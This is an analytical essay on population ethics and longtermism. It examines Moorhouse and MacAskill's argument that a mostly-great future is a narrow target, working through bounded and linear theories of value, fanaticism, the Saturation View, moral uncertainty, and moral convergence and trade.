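The hundredfold range is an extrapolation. If every step down from the most intense experience halved the intensity, it would take seven steps to get below a hundredth (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say around six). But they compared only the top two experiences, and the lower steps may be much smaller. The answers are also hard to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median scores for the two most intense pleasures were 9.6 and 8.5, a ratio of about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people squeeze very intense experiences into the top of the scale, but exaggerated ratio answers would produce the same gap. They acknowledge that respondents may exaggerate, misremember or struggle with ratios. However, they left out answers of 100 or more, which would have favoured their hypothesis. The Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic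 Scales of Pleasure and Pain* appears to describe the same pilot study, so it adds no independent support.

Even if the hundredfold range of intensity is reliable, it doesn't determine how much value a unit of resources can produce. If a mind that feels a hundred times as much pleasure also needs a hundred times as much energy, the value per unit of energy is the same. The survey gives some reason to doubt that ordinary happiness is close to the human maximum, but it can't show how far designed minds could exceed that maximum, or how much energy they would need to do so.

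Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument survives this uncertainty, because anyone who is unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should have a fat-tailed distribution in expectation. The effect on the fraction depends on how one averages. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that ordinary good lives are 0.8 times as valuable as the best use of the same resources, and a 10 percent chance that they are 0.001 times as valuable. The average of the two fractions is 0.72. But if an ordinary life is worth 1 unit either way, the best use is worth 1.25 units in the first case and 1,000 in the second, or about 101 on average, so the ratio of the averages is about 0.01. The low figure therefore assumes that units of value are comparable across the two cases, and that the stakes are far higher in the unlikely one.

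### Why a very good future may seem close

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill report that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 percent chance of the best future, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a psychological explanation for why a future just within reach can look nearly ideal. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they could get one more thing, but once they have it they find plenty left to improve. Psychologists call this return to an earlier level of satisfaction the hedonic treadmill. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people judge whole societies in the same way. The inhabitants of a seemingly near-ideal future would get used to it and see how much better things could be. If that kept happening, they would eventually realize that the best future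 had been much further away than it looked.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that the evidence for the treadmill is contested. Even if the effect is real, it does not show which judgement is wrong. People who get used to a wonderful society may see its faults more clearly, or they may stop appreciating what they have. If they have stopped appreciating it, their dissatisfaction would be the bias, and their earlier judgement that the society was nearly ideal could have been right.

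Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that the treadmill comparison suggests people will always notice what is missing. A society that is too small, or that has engineered its members to be satisfied with mediocre lives, might never produce any discontent. They concede that judgements about the value of the future are especially prone to bias because experience and theory do so little to constrain them. This applies equally to their estimate of how much a contented society would be missing and to the intuition that it would be missing very little.

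## How the fraction depends on the theory of value

Common-sense utopia can score near 0 or near 1 because moral views differ on how resources translate into value. To compare the views, we can imagine a utopia that stays around a single star and contains one unit of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilization from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies, containing about 10²² stars. If we generously assume that no star could yield more than one unit, Earth's descendants could produce at most about 10²² units.

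Moorhouse and MacAskill argue by elimination that few plausible views are easygoing. They claim that views without a ceiling on value are fussy about scale, and that most views with a ceiling are equivalent in practice to views without one. The remaining views put a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution. These are fussy about suffering unless good and bad cancel out before the ceiling applies, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think views that allow this have serious faults.

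### Value without a ceiling

On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value. The total view is the standard example. On such a view, common-sense utopia scores 10⁻²². Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would score one part in 20 billion, assuming nobody else would put the remaining galaxies to very good use. A civilization that used 60 percent of the resources at 80 percent of the best possible efficiency would score 0.48, just short of mostly great. If value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, even 80 percent efficiency would be hard to reach.

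Linear views are the only ones on which the value each large region of space adds does not depend on what happens elsewhere. This is a reason to favour them for anyone who finds it odd that a new society's worth should depend on people in another galaxy.

Even a total utilitarian might get diminishing returns from resources. She might care most about finding a way to create infinite value, or about bargaining with distant civilizations or any beings simulating our world. She would pursue the most promising chances first, so later resources would add less. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this possibility but reply that a future devoted to such goals is also a very specific target.

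They set aside two other kinds of unbounded view. In the first, value grows faster than resources, so it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner, which they find very implausible. The second has diminishing returns but no ceiling, and they consider it both less plausible and fussier than a view with a ceiling.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone should prefer a hard ceiling on value to a logarithm, which also has diminishing returns. If value is the logarithm of the number of happy people, a common-sense utopia of 10¹¹ people scores 11 ÷ 33, or one third, relative to 10²² copies of it, which would have 10³³ people. An ideal Milky Way scores about 0.69, so it is mostly great even though it is only one galaxy in 20 billion. A logarithmic view can therefore be fairly easygoing about scale. The reader also pointed out that enough barely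 happy lives would still outweigh any utopia on this view, although the number needed would be exponentially larger.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Someone who doubts that the billionth happy galaxy matters as much as the first may prefer a function that levels off, such as

u(x) = x ÷ (x + 0.25)

where x is the number of units of good in the universe. The value approaches 1 but never reaches it. In an otherwise empty universe, common-sense utopia scores 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, the same score that Moorhouse and MacAskill use in their illustration of an easygoing view.

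But the universe is probably not otherwise empty. On leading cosmological theories, the part that people can observe is a tiny portion of the whole, which may be infinite, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that vast numbers of alien civilizations exist. If the rest of the universe already contains B units of good, humanity can only add to that, and the score becomes

[u(B + 1) − u(B)] ÷ [u(B + 10²²) − u(B)]

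| Units of good elsewhere (B) | Score of common-sense utopia |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 |
| 10²² | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 10²⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻²² |

A single other utopia is enough to push the score below 0.5. If there is a hundred times as much good elsewhere as humanity could ever produce, the score is almost exactly the linear one, because the curve bends sharply only near its start. Further along, the short stretch that humanity can affect is almost straight, so each unit of good adds about as much as the one before.

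Something similar happens to views that care about averages. On average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, a small society can be as good as a vast one if its members are equally happy. Now add m people with wellbeing w to a background of n people whose average is c. The overall average changes by

m(w − c) ÷ (n + m)

When n is much larger than m, this is close to (m ÷ n)(w − c), so adding twice as many people has twice the effect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves more generally that, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view, which is linear and has the background average as its threshold.

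This step of the elimination relies on facts about places nobody can observe. Its conclusion also implies that the value of a happy society on Earth depends heavily on whether aliens are happy, which is awkward for people who favour a ceiling.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

A difference-making view avoids that dependence by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. With the function above, common-sense utopia then scores 0.8 however many aliens there are. But it scores this high only if the ceiling is low. If the constant were 10²² instead of 0.25, the utopia would score about 2 × 10⁻²², and the view would again be nearly linear over everything people could reach.

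A low ceiling also makes the zero point matter more. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* noted that humanity could die out tomorrow or after a pleasant billion years, and that these can hardly both be worth 0. A billion good years around one star are negligible on a linear view, but might have most of the attainable value on a low-ceiling view. In reply, one of the essay's two writers agreed that they should at least have specified near-term extinction.

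The main objection to difference-making views concerns uncertainty. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining such a view in a natural way with risk aversion, which can take the form of a ceiling on value, violates stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

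Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with even odds. Plan A adds 10 units in both cases, so the total is 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 units in the first case and 1 in the second, so the total is 21 or 11. Plan B is plainly better, since its two equally likely totals are each one unit higher than plan A's. But under a view with a ceiling on humanity's contribution, plan A scores 0.98 and plan B scores 0.89, because 21 units count for hardly more than 10.

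The forum post *Better difference-making views* describes several repairs. One lines up each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. In the example, doing nothing gives a total of 0 or 10. Plan A's worst and best results each beat those of doing nothing by 10, and plan B's beat them by 11, so plan B wins. If the amount of good elsewhere is known, this repair does not affect the score of common-sense utopia. So this objection alone may not rule out an easygoing view.

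### Whether good cancels bad

Any large future will probably contain some bad things, and a view that caps value can handle them in two ways. Let g be the units of good, b the units of bad, and v the capped function, with v(−x) = −v(x) if good and bad count equally.

Separate aggregation: v(g) + v(−b)

Joint aggregation: v(g − b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad. With v(x) = x ÷ (x + 0.25), the second future scores 0.95 under both separate and joint aggregation. Separate aggregation subtracts v(1) from v(10), so the first future scores 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, much worse than the second. Joint aggregation applies v to the net 9 units of good, so the first future scores 0.97, slightly better than the second.

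On the separate method, the first unit of bad does most of the damage that any amount could do, while extra goods add little once they are near the ceiling. If a civilization occupied all 10²² stars and one star were as bad as common-sense utopia is good, the civilization's goods would be worth almost exactly 1 and its bads −0.8, so it would score 0.2. One star in 10²² is the same share as about four millionths of a cent out of today's global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion.

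The table compares four futures, with 10²⁴ units elsewhere for the view that caps the value of the whole universe.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Ideal Milky Way | All stars in use, one of them bad | All stars in use, at a thousandth of the best efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 | 0.001 |
| Ceiling on the universe | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 | 0.001 |
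| Low ceiling on humanity's part, separate | 0.8 | almost 1 | 0.2 | almost 1 |
| Low ceiling on humanity's part, joint | 0.8 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Only the last view gives a high score to all four futures. The low score in the row above depends on the size of the unit in which we count goods and bads. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that nothing seems to settle whether the units should be moments, whole lives or galaxies. Suppose a life has 10 units of joy and 1 of pain. If we count moments, the pain counts as a separate bad and the life scores 0.18. If we count lives, the life is one good worth 9 units and scores 0.97. If we count galaxies, terrible suffering around one star doesn't count as a bad when the rest of the galaxy is happy. Separate aggregation therefore gives heavy weight to tiny amounts of suffering only if the units are small.

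Joint aggregation has no such problem with units, but a very small change can greatly alter the score. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly offset some number of happy galaxies, the total is zero, so the civilization is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the total to 1 unit and the score to 0.8, although almost nothing about the civilization has changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe.

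One commenter proposed a joint view that avoids this fault by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. Adding one happy star system to millions of galaxies hardly changes the average or the population, so the score hardly changes. One of the essay's writers replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest view of this kind, and agreed that it avoids the tipping. He objected that the view still has to be difference-making to stay easygoing, that it makes the value of new people depend on unrelated people, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation.

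The last objection applies to any view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. If the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 and the best is worth 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst cancels out an otherwise certain best future. Limiting the bad as well creates a different problem, because in a world already close to the lower limit, a joint view could favour a 50–50 gamble between adding a vast amount of further suffering and adding enough good to make up for the suffering already there.

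Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoingness is unlikely, partly because only a narrow range of the possible views are easygoing. That is weak evidence, since one view can deserve more credence than a dozen others. Their case depends on whether easygoing views have worse faults than linear views, which have a well-known fault themselves.

### The charge of fanaticism

On a linear view, a 0.001 percent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is 10¹⁷ times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia (10⁻⁵ of the best feasible future's value, against 10⁻²²). Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that something seems wrong with this conclusion. A rule against taking such gambles would not raise the fraction, because the fraction comes from how the view ranks the gamble against the utopia.

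Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that any guaranteed outcome, however good, is worse than some gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of a better one. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on how to value populations, gives a harsher example. On the total view, a guarantee of a billion galaxies of bliss would be worse than a gamble with a one in ten million chance of a good enough outcome, even if the gamble almost always produced a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering.

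Fanaticism is hard to avoid because every step towards it looks sensible. Exchanging a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9 percent chance of ten times as much wellbeing seems a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²², but if each prospect is better than the one before, the last must be better than the guarantee.

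Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) shows that every theory of value has at least one of three drawbacks: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A theory is reckless if it implies that one should give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. It is timid if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. It is non-transitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Linear views are reckless, and views that put a ceiling on value are timid.

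For common-sense utopia, timidity seems a much smaller drawback. If that utopia scores 0.8, timidity means turning down any gamble with more than a 20 percent chance of extinction, which many people would call prudent. This is the best argument for an easygoing view, because people can reasonably be more confident in that judgement than in any principle about distant galaxies or how good and bad cancel out.

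*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post prompted by the paradox, offers a more radical response. It argues that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to bad results, and that the theory breaks down when values are huge. If so, linear views need not imply anything absurd about gambles. But the fraction would also lose its meaning for the largest futures, because gambles define the scale of value.

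The charge of fanaticism is a stronger reason to think value has an upper limit than to think that limit is low. A limit that only a billion well-used galaxies could approach would rule out fanaticism in principle, but the 0.001 percent gamble would still be far better than common-sense utopia. An easygoing view also requires judging that a hundred billion happy people already come close to the limit.

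### A ceiling that rewards variety

The view in Forethought's draft, which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, puts a ceiling on value but is still fussy. It starts from the objection that nearly all standard theories imply that the best use of fixed resources is to find the most efficient kind of happy life and copy it as many times as possible. MacAskill thinks a future with a wide range of excellent lives would be better.

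On the Saturation View, every possible kind of experience has a place on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place and in a small area around it. More experiences of a similar kind add more value, but the value any area can contribute is limited. The value of a world is the total value from good experiences minus the total disvalue from bad ones.

A toy version has nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. The brightness of a square is x ÷ (x + 1), where x is the amount of wellbeing that reaches it, so a square has half its maximum brightness when x is 1 and three quarters when x is 3. In MacAskill's example, endless copies of one experience light at most six squares, so they can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. The full theory would need at least trillions of trillions of squares, so a future made of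 copies would get almost none of the attainable value.

In his replies to readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill concludes that the target is very narrow. Even a future full of joyful and diverse lives could miss most of the value if all of them were human-inspired, with no alien-like or artificial life. A civilization that fully lit 5 percent of the map would score about 0.05. He does not score common-sense utopia, but a hundred billion people would probably light much less than 5 percent. On this view, a guarantee is better than any gamble whose chance of success is smaller than the guarantee's share of the maximum value. If the utopia's share were below 0.00001, the 0.001 percent gamble could still be better.

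The view is an exception to the argument that a cap on the value of the whole universe makes value linear in practice. Aliens reduce the value of human lives only if their experiences are similar to ours, so even vast numbers of very different aliens would leave humanity's part of the map dark. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, though, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times. A reader objected that nothing anyone did could then add value. The draft suggests allowing infinitely small increases in brightness, so that a new happy life would still be an improvement.

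The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that replacing copies of one life with a variety of lives makes some lives worse and none better. *The reified referent*, a critical forum post, uses the same reasoning to reject the claim that a change can improve the world without benefiting any individual. MacAskill replies that requiring that someone benefit would also rule out any independent value in nature, art or knowledge. He adds that few people would choose to repeat their single best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. This preference is good evidence about what people want within a life, but weaker evidence about what makes a population better, because the person who chooses a varied life also gets to enjoy it.

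### When suffering counts for more

On some views, no amount of happiness makes up for suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson holds that positive welfare does not exist and that the best possible population size is zero. If he is right, extinction is at least as good as any other future. No future can then be assigned the value 1, so the fraction is undefined.

Less absolute views give suffering extra weight. Suppose a civilization uses every star, a share s of its resources produces suffering, the rest produces happiness of equal intensity, and suffering counts w times as much. On a linear view its score is

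(1 − s) − w × s

If s is 5 percent, the score is 0.75 when w is 4, 0.45 when w is 10, and −4.05 when w is 100. The score is negative when s exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + w), which is 20 percent for a weight of 4 and about 9 percent for a weight of 10. In draft work, MacAskill estimates a weight of around 4 to 10, allowing for moral uncertainty. With such weights, a future with a modest share of suffering can still be worth having, though it may no longer be mostly great. Much larger weights could make F negative even if terrible futures are rare.

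Views that put a ceiling on value have to decide whether the badness of suffering has a limit too. If it does not, fanaticism returns, this time about avoiding bad outcomes. Forethought's draft describes a view that ranks a billion galaxies of certain suffering above a billion times as many galaxies of bliss, if the bliss comes with an unimaginably small chance of creating enough lives that are just barely bad. If the badness of suffering does have a limit, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, adding any further amount of similar suffering could be acceptable in order to create one barely good life. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against the Saturation View, but he expects every alternative to have implications about as bad.

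### Averaging across moral views

People who are unsure which view is right need a way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a credence of one third in each view. In their example, the two bounded views aggregate good and bad jointly.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
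| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 1.6001 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.533

That is about 53 percent, which the essay rounds up to 54. The calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. But each view determines only the ratios within its own column, so multiplying a whole column by a million would represent the view equally well. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill calls equating the stakes in this way a big mistake, since the range from 0 to 1 is only a matter of notation.

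Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options to show how much the choice of a theory of value matters. The safety-focused option has a 5 percent chance of eutopia, a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia.

If eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia the worst, the safety-focused option scores 0.05 and the upside-focused option 0.6 on the unbounded view. On the view with both bounds, the scores are 0.77 and 0.6. On the view with only an upper bound, they are 0.77 and −999.3, because the upside-focused option has a 10 percent chance of an outcome worth −10,000.

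Other methods equate the views' stakes over a different part of the scale, such as the full range from the worst future to the best. Variance normalization gives each view's scores the same variance, which requires a probability for each outcome. The pairwise method compares two views at a time. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound both count suffering without limit, so the worst future should be worth −10,000 on both. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view. The two bounded views have the same upper limit on good, so the best future should be worth 1 on both.

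The next table applies each method to the illustration. The scores of the two options are comparable only within a row.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia as a share of the best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 0.53 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
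| Variance, if the four futures are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise judgements | 167 | 1,667 | 0.0003 |

The safety-focused option scores much higher on the first method, and the upside-focused option scores ten times as high on the last. The variance result is not robust, since Moorhouse and MacAskill use their own assumptions about the outcomes and find the two options almost equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. The last column matters more for the fraction, because common-sense utopia can be worth about half as much as the best feasible future or less than a thousandth as much, with the same three views and the same credences.

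Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the three methods that use distances between extreme futures, because those distances depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the region people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best future over a billion times better. Someone who kept setting that future's value at 1 would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions such as whether to save a fixed number of lives. It seems absurd that discovering a bigger universe should sharply reduce the weight of the views on which size matters most.

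On the two methods they find more plausible, variance and pairwise comparison, they say that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. A combined ranking would then be fussy even for someone who thinks a bounded view is more likely to be true. But they also mention an opposing argument. Before learning what the world was like, a supporter of an unbounded view would want to give up influence in worlds like ours for more influence in worlds where people could create far more value, perhaps an infinite amount. The unbounded view should then have very little influence on the combined ranking in our world, and the combined score of common-sense utopia would move back towards the 0.8 that both bounded views give it.

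## Futures reached by moral agreement or compromise

On a fussy view, a mostly-great future is a small target that a society drifting at random would almost certainly miss, but people can aim for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to reaching a small, distant island by ship. The whole crew might want to get there and navigate well. A few might take a small boat while the others go elsewhere. Or the ship might arrive even though nobody on board cares about the island, because the sailors get paid only if they do their jobs. Moorhouse and MacAskill put most of their hope in something like the second case, in which a minority wants the best outcome and makes a deal with everyone else.

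### Would most people come to aim at the best?

Moral convergence means that people with power come to hold the correct moral view, or the one they would endorse on reflection, and act on it. A surprising number of people who commented on drafts of the essay thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in achieving it. Forethought considers widespread convergence unlikely even if no catastrophe or early lock-in prevents it.

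People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. But health and wealth help with almost any aim, so this agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both. Some of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

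People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more. Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two people who start with the same view grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would leave them, on average, ten times as far apart. The model assumes that good arguments do not draw people towards any particular view. If each step also closed a fixed share of the distance to the best-supported view, the average distance between people would eventually stop growing.

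Past moral progress might be evidence of such a pull. Prevailing views on slavery, women and democracy have improved over the last few centuries, and World Values Survey data show a general shift towards secular values and self-expression as economies develop. Forethought replies that people whose values came out of this history will see it as progress. Liberal societies may also have spread because they did better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that philosophers who cite converging views in defence of objective moral facts also need a historical account of why people's views changed.

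The trend is uncertain. Forethought cites, but has not checked, research by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev that found Western countries and the rest of the world growing further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality. Progress so far has also often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens and people who will never exist cannot do. Designers could make digital minds that never complain, however they are treated.

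#### Better advice and more money

Advanced AI might resolve moral disagreements that human philosophers have failed to resolve. It could correct factual mistakes and point out errors in reasoning, and each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. If most moral disagreement comes from mistakes of fact or reasoning, people's moral views would end up much closer together.

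People would still have to want advice on whether their values are wrong. Forethought observes that politicians seldom ask for this, and instead choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. A person may also buy their partner a birthday present despite suspecting that, after endless reflection, they would see no reason to favour the partner over a stranger. Even if someone did ask for moral advice, a conclusion that takes a million years of thought may be impossible to explain to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

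Abundance might help in a different way. Most people care a lot about themselves and a little about others, but their own needs are easier to satisfy. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

√x + 0.001y

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. The first dollars spent on themselves matter far more to them. But each further dollar adds less, and beyond $250,000 it adds less than a dollar spent on doing good. With a million dollars, this person would give away three quarters. With a billion, they would give away 99.975 percent, although they are no more generous than before.

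Forethought accepts that in a very rich society most resources will go to the desires that take the most resources to satisfy. But selfish desires can also be endless. People may want to collect galaxies, live twice as long, make more copies of themselves, or outdo a rival's galaxy-sized art. Others may devote their fortunes to a mistaken ideology.

Today's billionaires provide a weak test of the abundance argument. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5 percent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income. Forethought estimated the $50 billion from the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022, attributing about a quarter of it to billionaires because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. It also notes that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income,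 so giving may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend, which fits the abundance argument much better than 6 percent does. Which figure is the better guide depends on what eventually happens to the reinvested money, and much of that is undecided.

#### With or without moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would come to share and act on the same moral views, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem alien to most people, and they may have little wish to act on it. If people can sincerely believe that something is right without feeling any urge to do it, everyone might learn the truth without changing their behavior. If moral belief always motivates, people might avoid learning the truth, as many now avoid lectures about giving to charity. If there are no objective moral facts, people would be more willing to act on their own conclusions,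 but nothing would make those conclusions match. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and shared human preferences are far too vague to settle that.

If there are no moral facts, the argument depends on value per unit of resources being fat-tailed. If many kinds of experience came close to the best, two utilitarians could choose different ones and each would still find the other's future mostly great. The argument for a world with moral facts depends on a guess about how strange those facts would be, which is hard to check before anyone knows them.

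Some readers told Forethought that they expect to want other people, especially those similar to themselves, to get what those people want. If most people felt this way after reflection, the differences between their aims would matter much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that everyone may have changed beyond recognition by then, and they compare the readers' expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

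In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He expects that, if people bargain successfully, a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be only modestly worse than one shaped by his own, "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". Christiano thinks people become more generous when they consider the distant future, and that they mostly endorse whatever they would want on reflection. He sees favouring one's nation or species as only a mild distortion of wanting everyone to flourish. He admits that these impressions come mainly from academics and intellectuals.

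If Christiano's own values would produce the best feasible future, a factor of 10 would mean a score of 10 percent, the top of MacAskill's range. Christiano doesn't claim that his values would do this, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

Christiano expects patient people to gain influence over time, so he describes people who care about the distant future. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of his essay, objects that this group includes religious fundamentalists, Nazis and ethnic supremacists. Impartial concern for others may have wider appeal in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatical movements have spread quickly in times of fear. Fanatics are also more willing to seize power and silence their opponents. The critique concludes that nobody should be confident fanatics will lose, though it doesn't predict that they will win. This uncertainty is a serious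 problem for an estimate that allows for only a modest difference in values.

### Dividing up the galaxies

A moral trade is an exchange between parties with different values that makes the world better by each party's values. *Moral trade*, a reference entry that points readers to the philosopher Toby Ord's 2015 paper on the idea, gives an example. Greg badly wants Paul to become a vegetarian, and Paul badly wants Greg to give more to the poor. Paul gives up meat, Greg gives 1 percent of his income to the poor in exchange, and both think the world is better for it.

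If people can trade, most of them would not have to converge on what is best. Forethought supposes only that a minority does, perhaps as few as one person in a million (about 8,000 people today), and that these people want to spend most of what they own on whatever is best.

Suppose 99 percent of people hold a common-sense view with a low ceiling on value, 1 percent are total utilitarians, and the two groups split the 20 billion reachable galaxies in proportion to their numbers. If the utilitarians see almost no value in what the majority does with its share, they score the future at about 0.01. If the majority instead takes only the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, the majority still scores the future at almost 1, because one galaxy holds far more than it needs. The utilitarians' score rises to 0.99999999995, because they give up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

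The majority needs a reason to agree, but a small one may be enough, such as gaining the minority's claims to places near Earth. The majority must also be willing to let others use distant space as they like. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill imagines environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. Environmentalists who wanted most of the cosmos left empty would refuse this arrangement.

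Groups may also have reason to trade if some want resources sooner than others, or if some prefer a safe claim nearby over a distant galaxy that aliens might already occupy. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts unbreakable and to find deals with very little effort. It mostly imagines people bargaining before they settle space, so they would trade claims to galaxies that nobody has reached.

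#### When both sides always want more

Trade helps much less when both views are linear, because each side values every additional galaxy as much as the last. Their best hope is a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on both views. If hedonists care only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members have plenty of both.

Suppose two groups each own half the resources, and each sees no value in what the other would do alone. Without a deal, each scores the future at 0.5. A hybrid society that both groups valued at 0.6 would be better for both, but even a perfect hybrid, worth 1 to both, would only double their scores. If the best use of resources on each view is very specific, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, a hybrid might be worth only 0.05 to each group, and both would do better alone.

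People with similar moral views are not necessarily better trading partners. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods may find no activity that satisfies them both, while either could easily make a deal with someone who cares about forests.

If the correct view is linear, then, a lot depends on how much its supporters own at the start. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences at the time of the bargaining, altruists make up about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this assumes that about a tenth of the population has roughly linear preferences. Today such preferences are rare and mostly belong to altruists, but the abundance argument suggests that great wealth would lead many more people to pursue whatever they can never get enough of.

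With N = 1,000, altruists are 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent, of the people with linear preferences. If everyone else is satisfied with resources close to home, only people with linear preferences compete for the rest, and the correct view controls about 1 percent of what they are competing for. To turn that share into a fraction of the best feasible future, let s be the correct view's share, e the value its supporters get from each unit of resources, and r the value everyone else gets, with e and r measured against the best possible use:

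value = s × e + (1 − s) × r

The value equals 1 percent if s is 0.01, e is 1 and r is 0. For s to be 0.01, every altruist must have reached the correct view and own as much as the average person with linear preferences. For e to be 1, these altruists must use their share perfectly. For r to be 0, everyone else's actions must add no net value, with no gains from trade and no harm from threats.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in these assumptions. If only half the altruists have the correct view, the value is 0.5 percent. If wealth gives everyone linear preferences, s falls to 1 in 1,000 and the value to 0.1 percent. But if other people's projects are worth even a twentieth of the best use, the value rises to about 6 percent, which is within MacAskill's range. Five sixths of that value would come from people who were not aiming at the best use.

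MacAskill thinks the prospect of partial convergence and trade puts the expected value of the future "comfortably above 1%", setting aside the risk of vast suffering, but not close to that of the best future.

#### Paying for what everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a more promising deal between people with linear preferences. Imagine a million people who own a galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves or with happy civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of happy civilizations at only 0.001, and does not care about anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If all of them switch to happy civilizations, each gets

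1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units

A thousandfold gain is far more than two groups could get from a hybrid good. This gain is possible because all these people share one aim, even though each cares about it very little. A future could therefore go well with few committed altruists.

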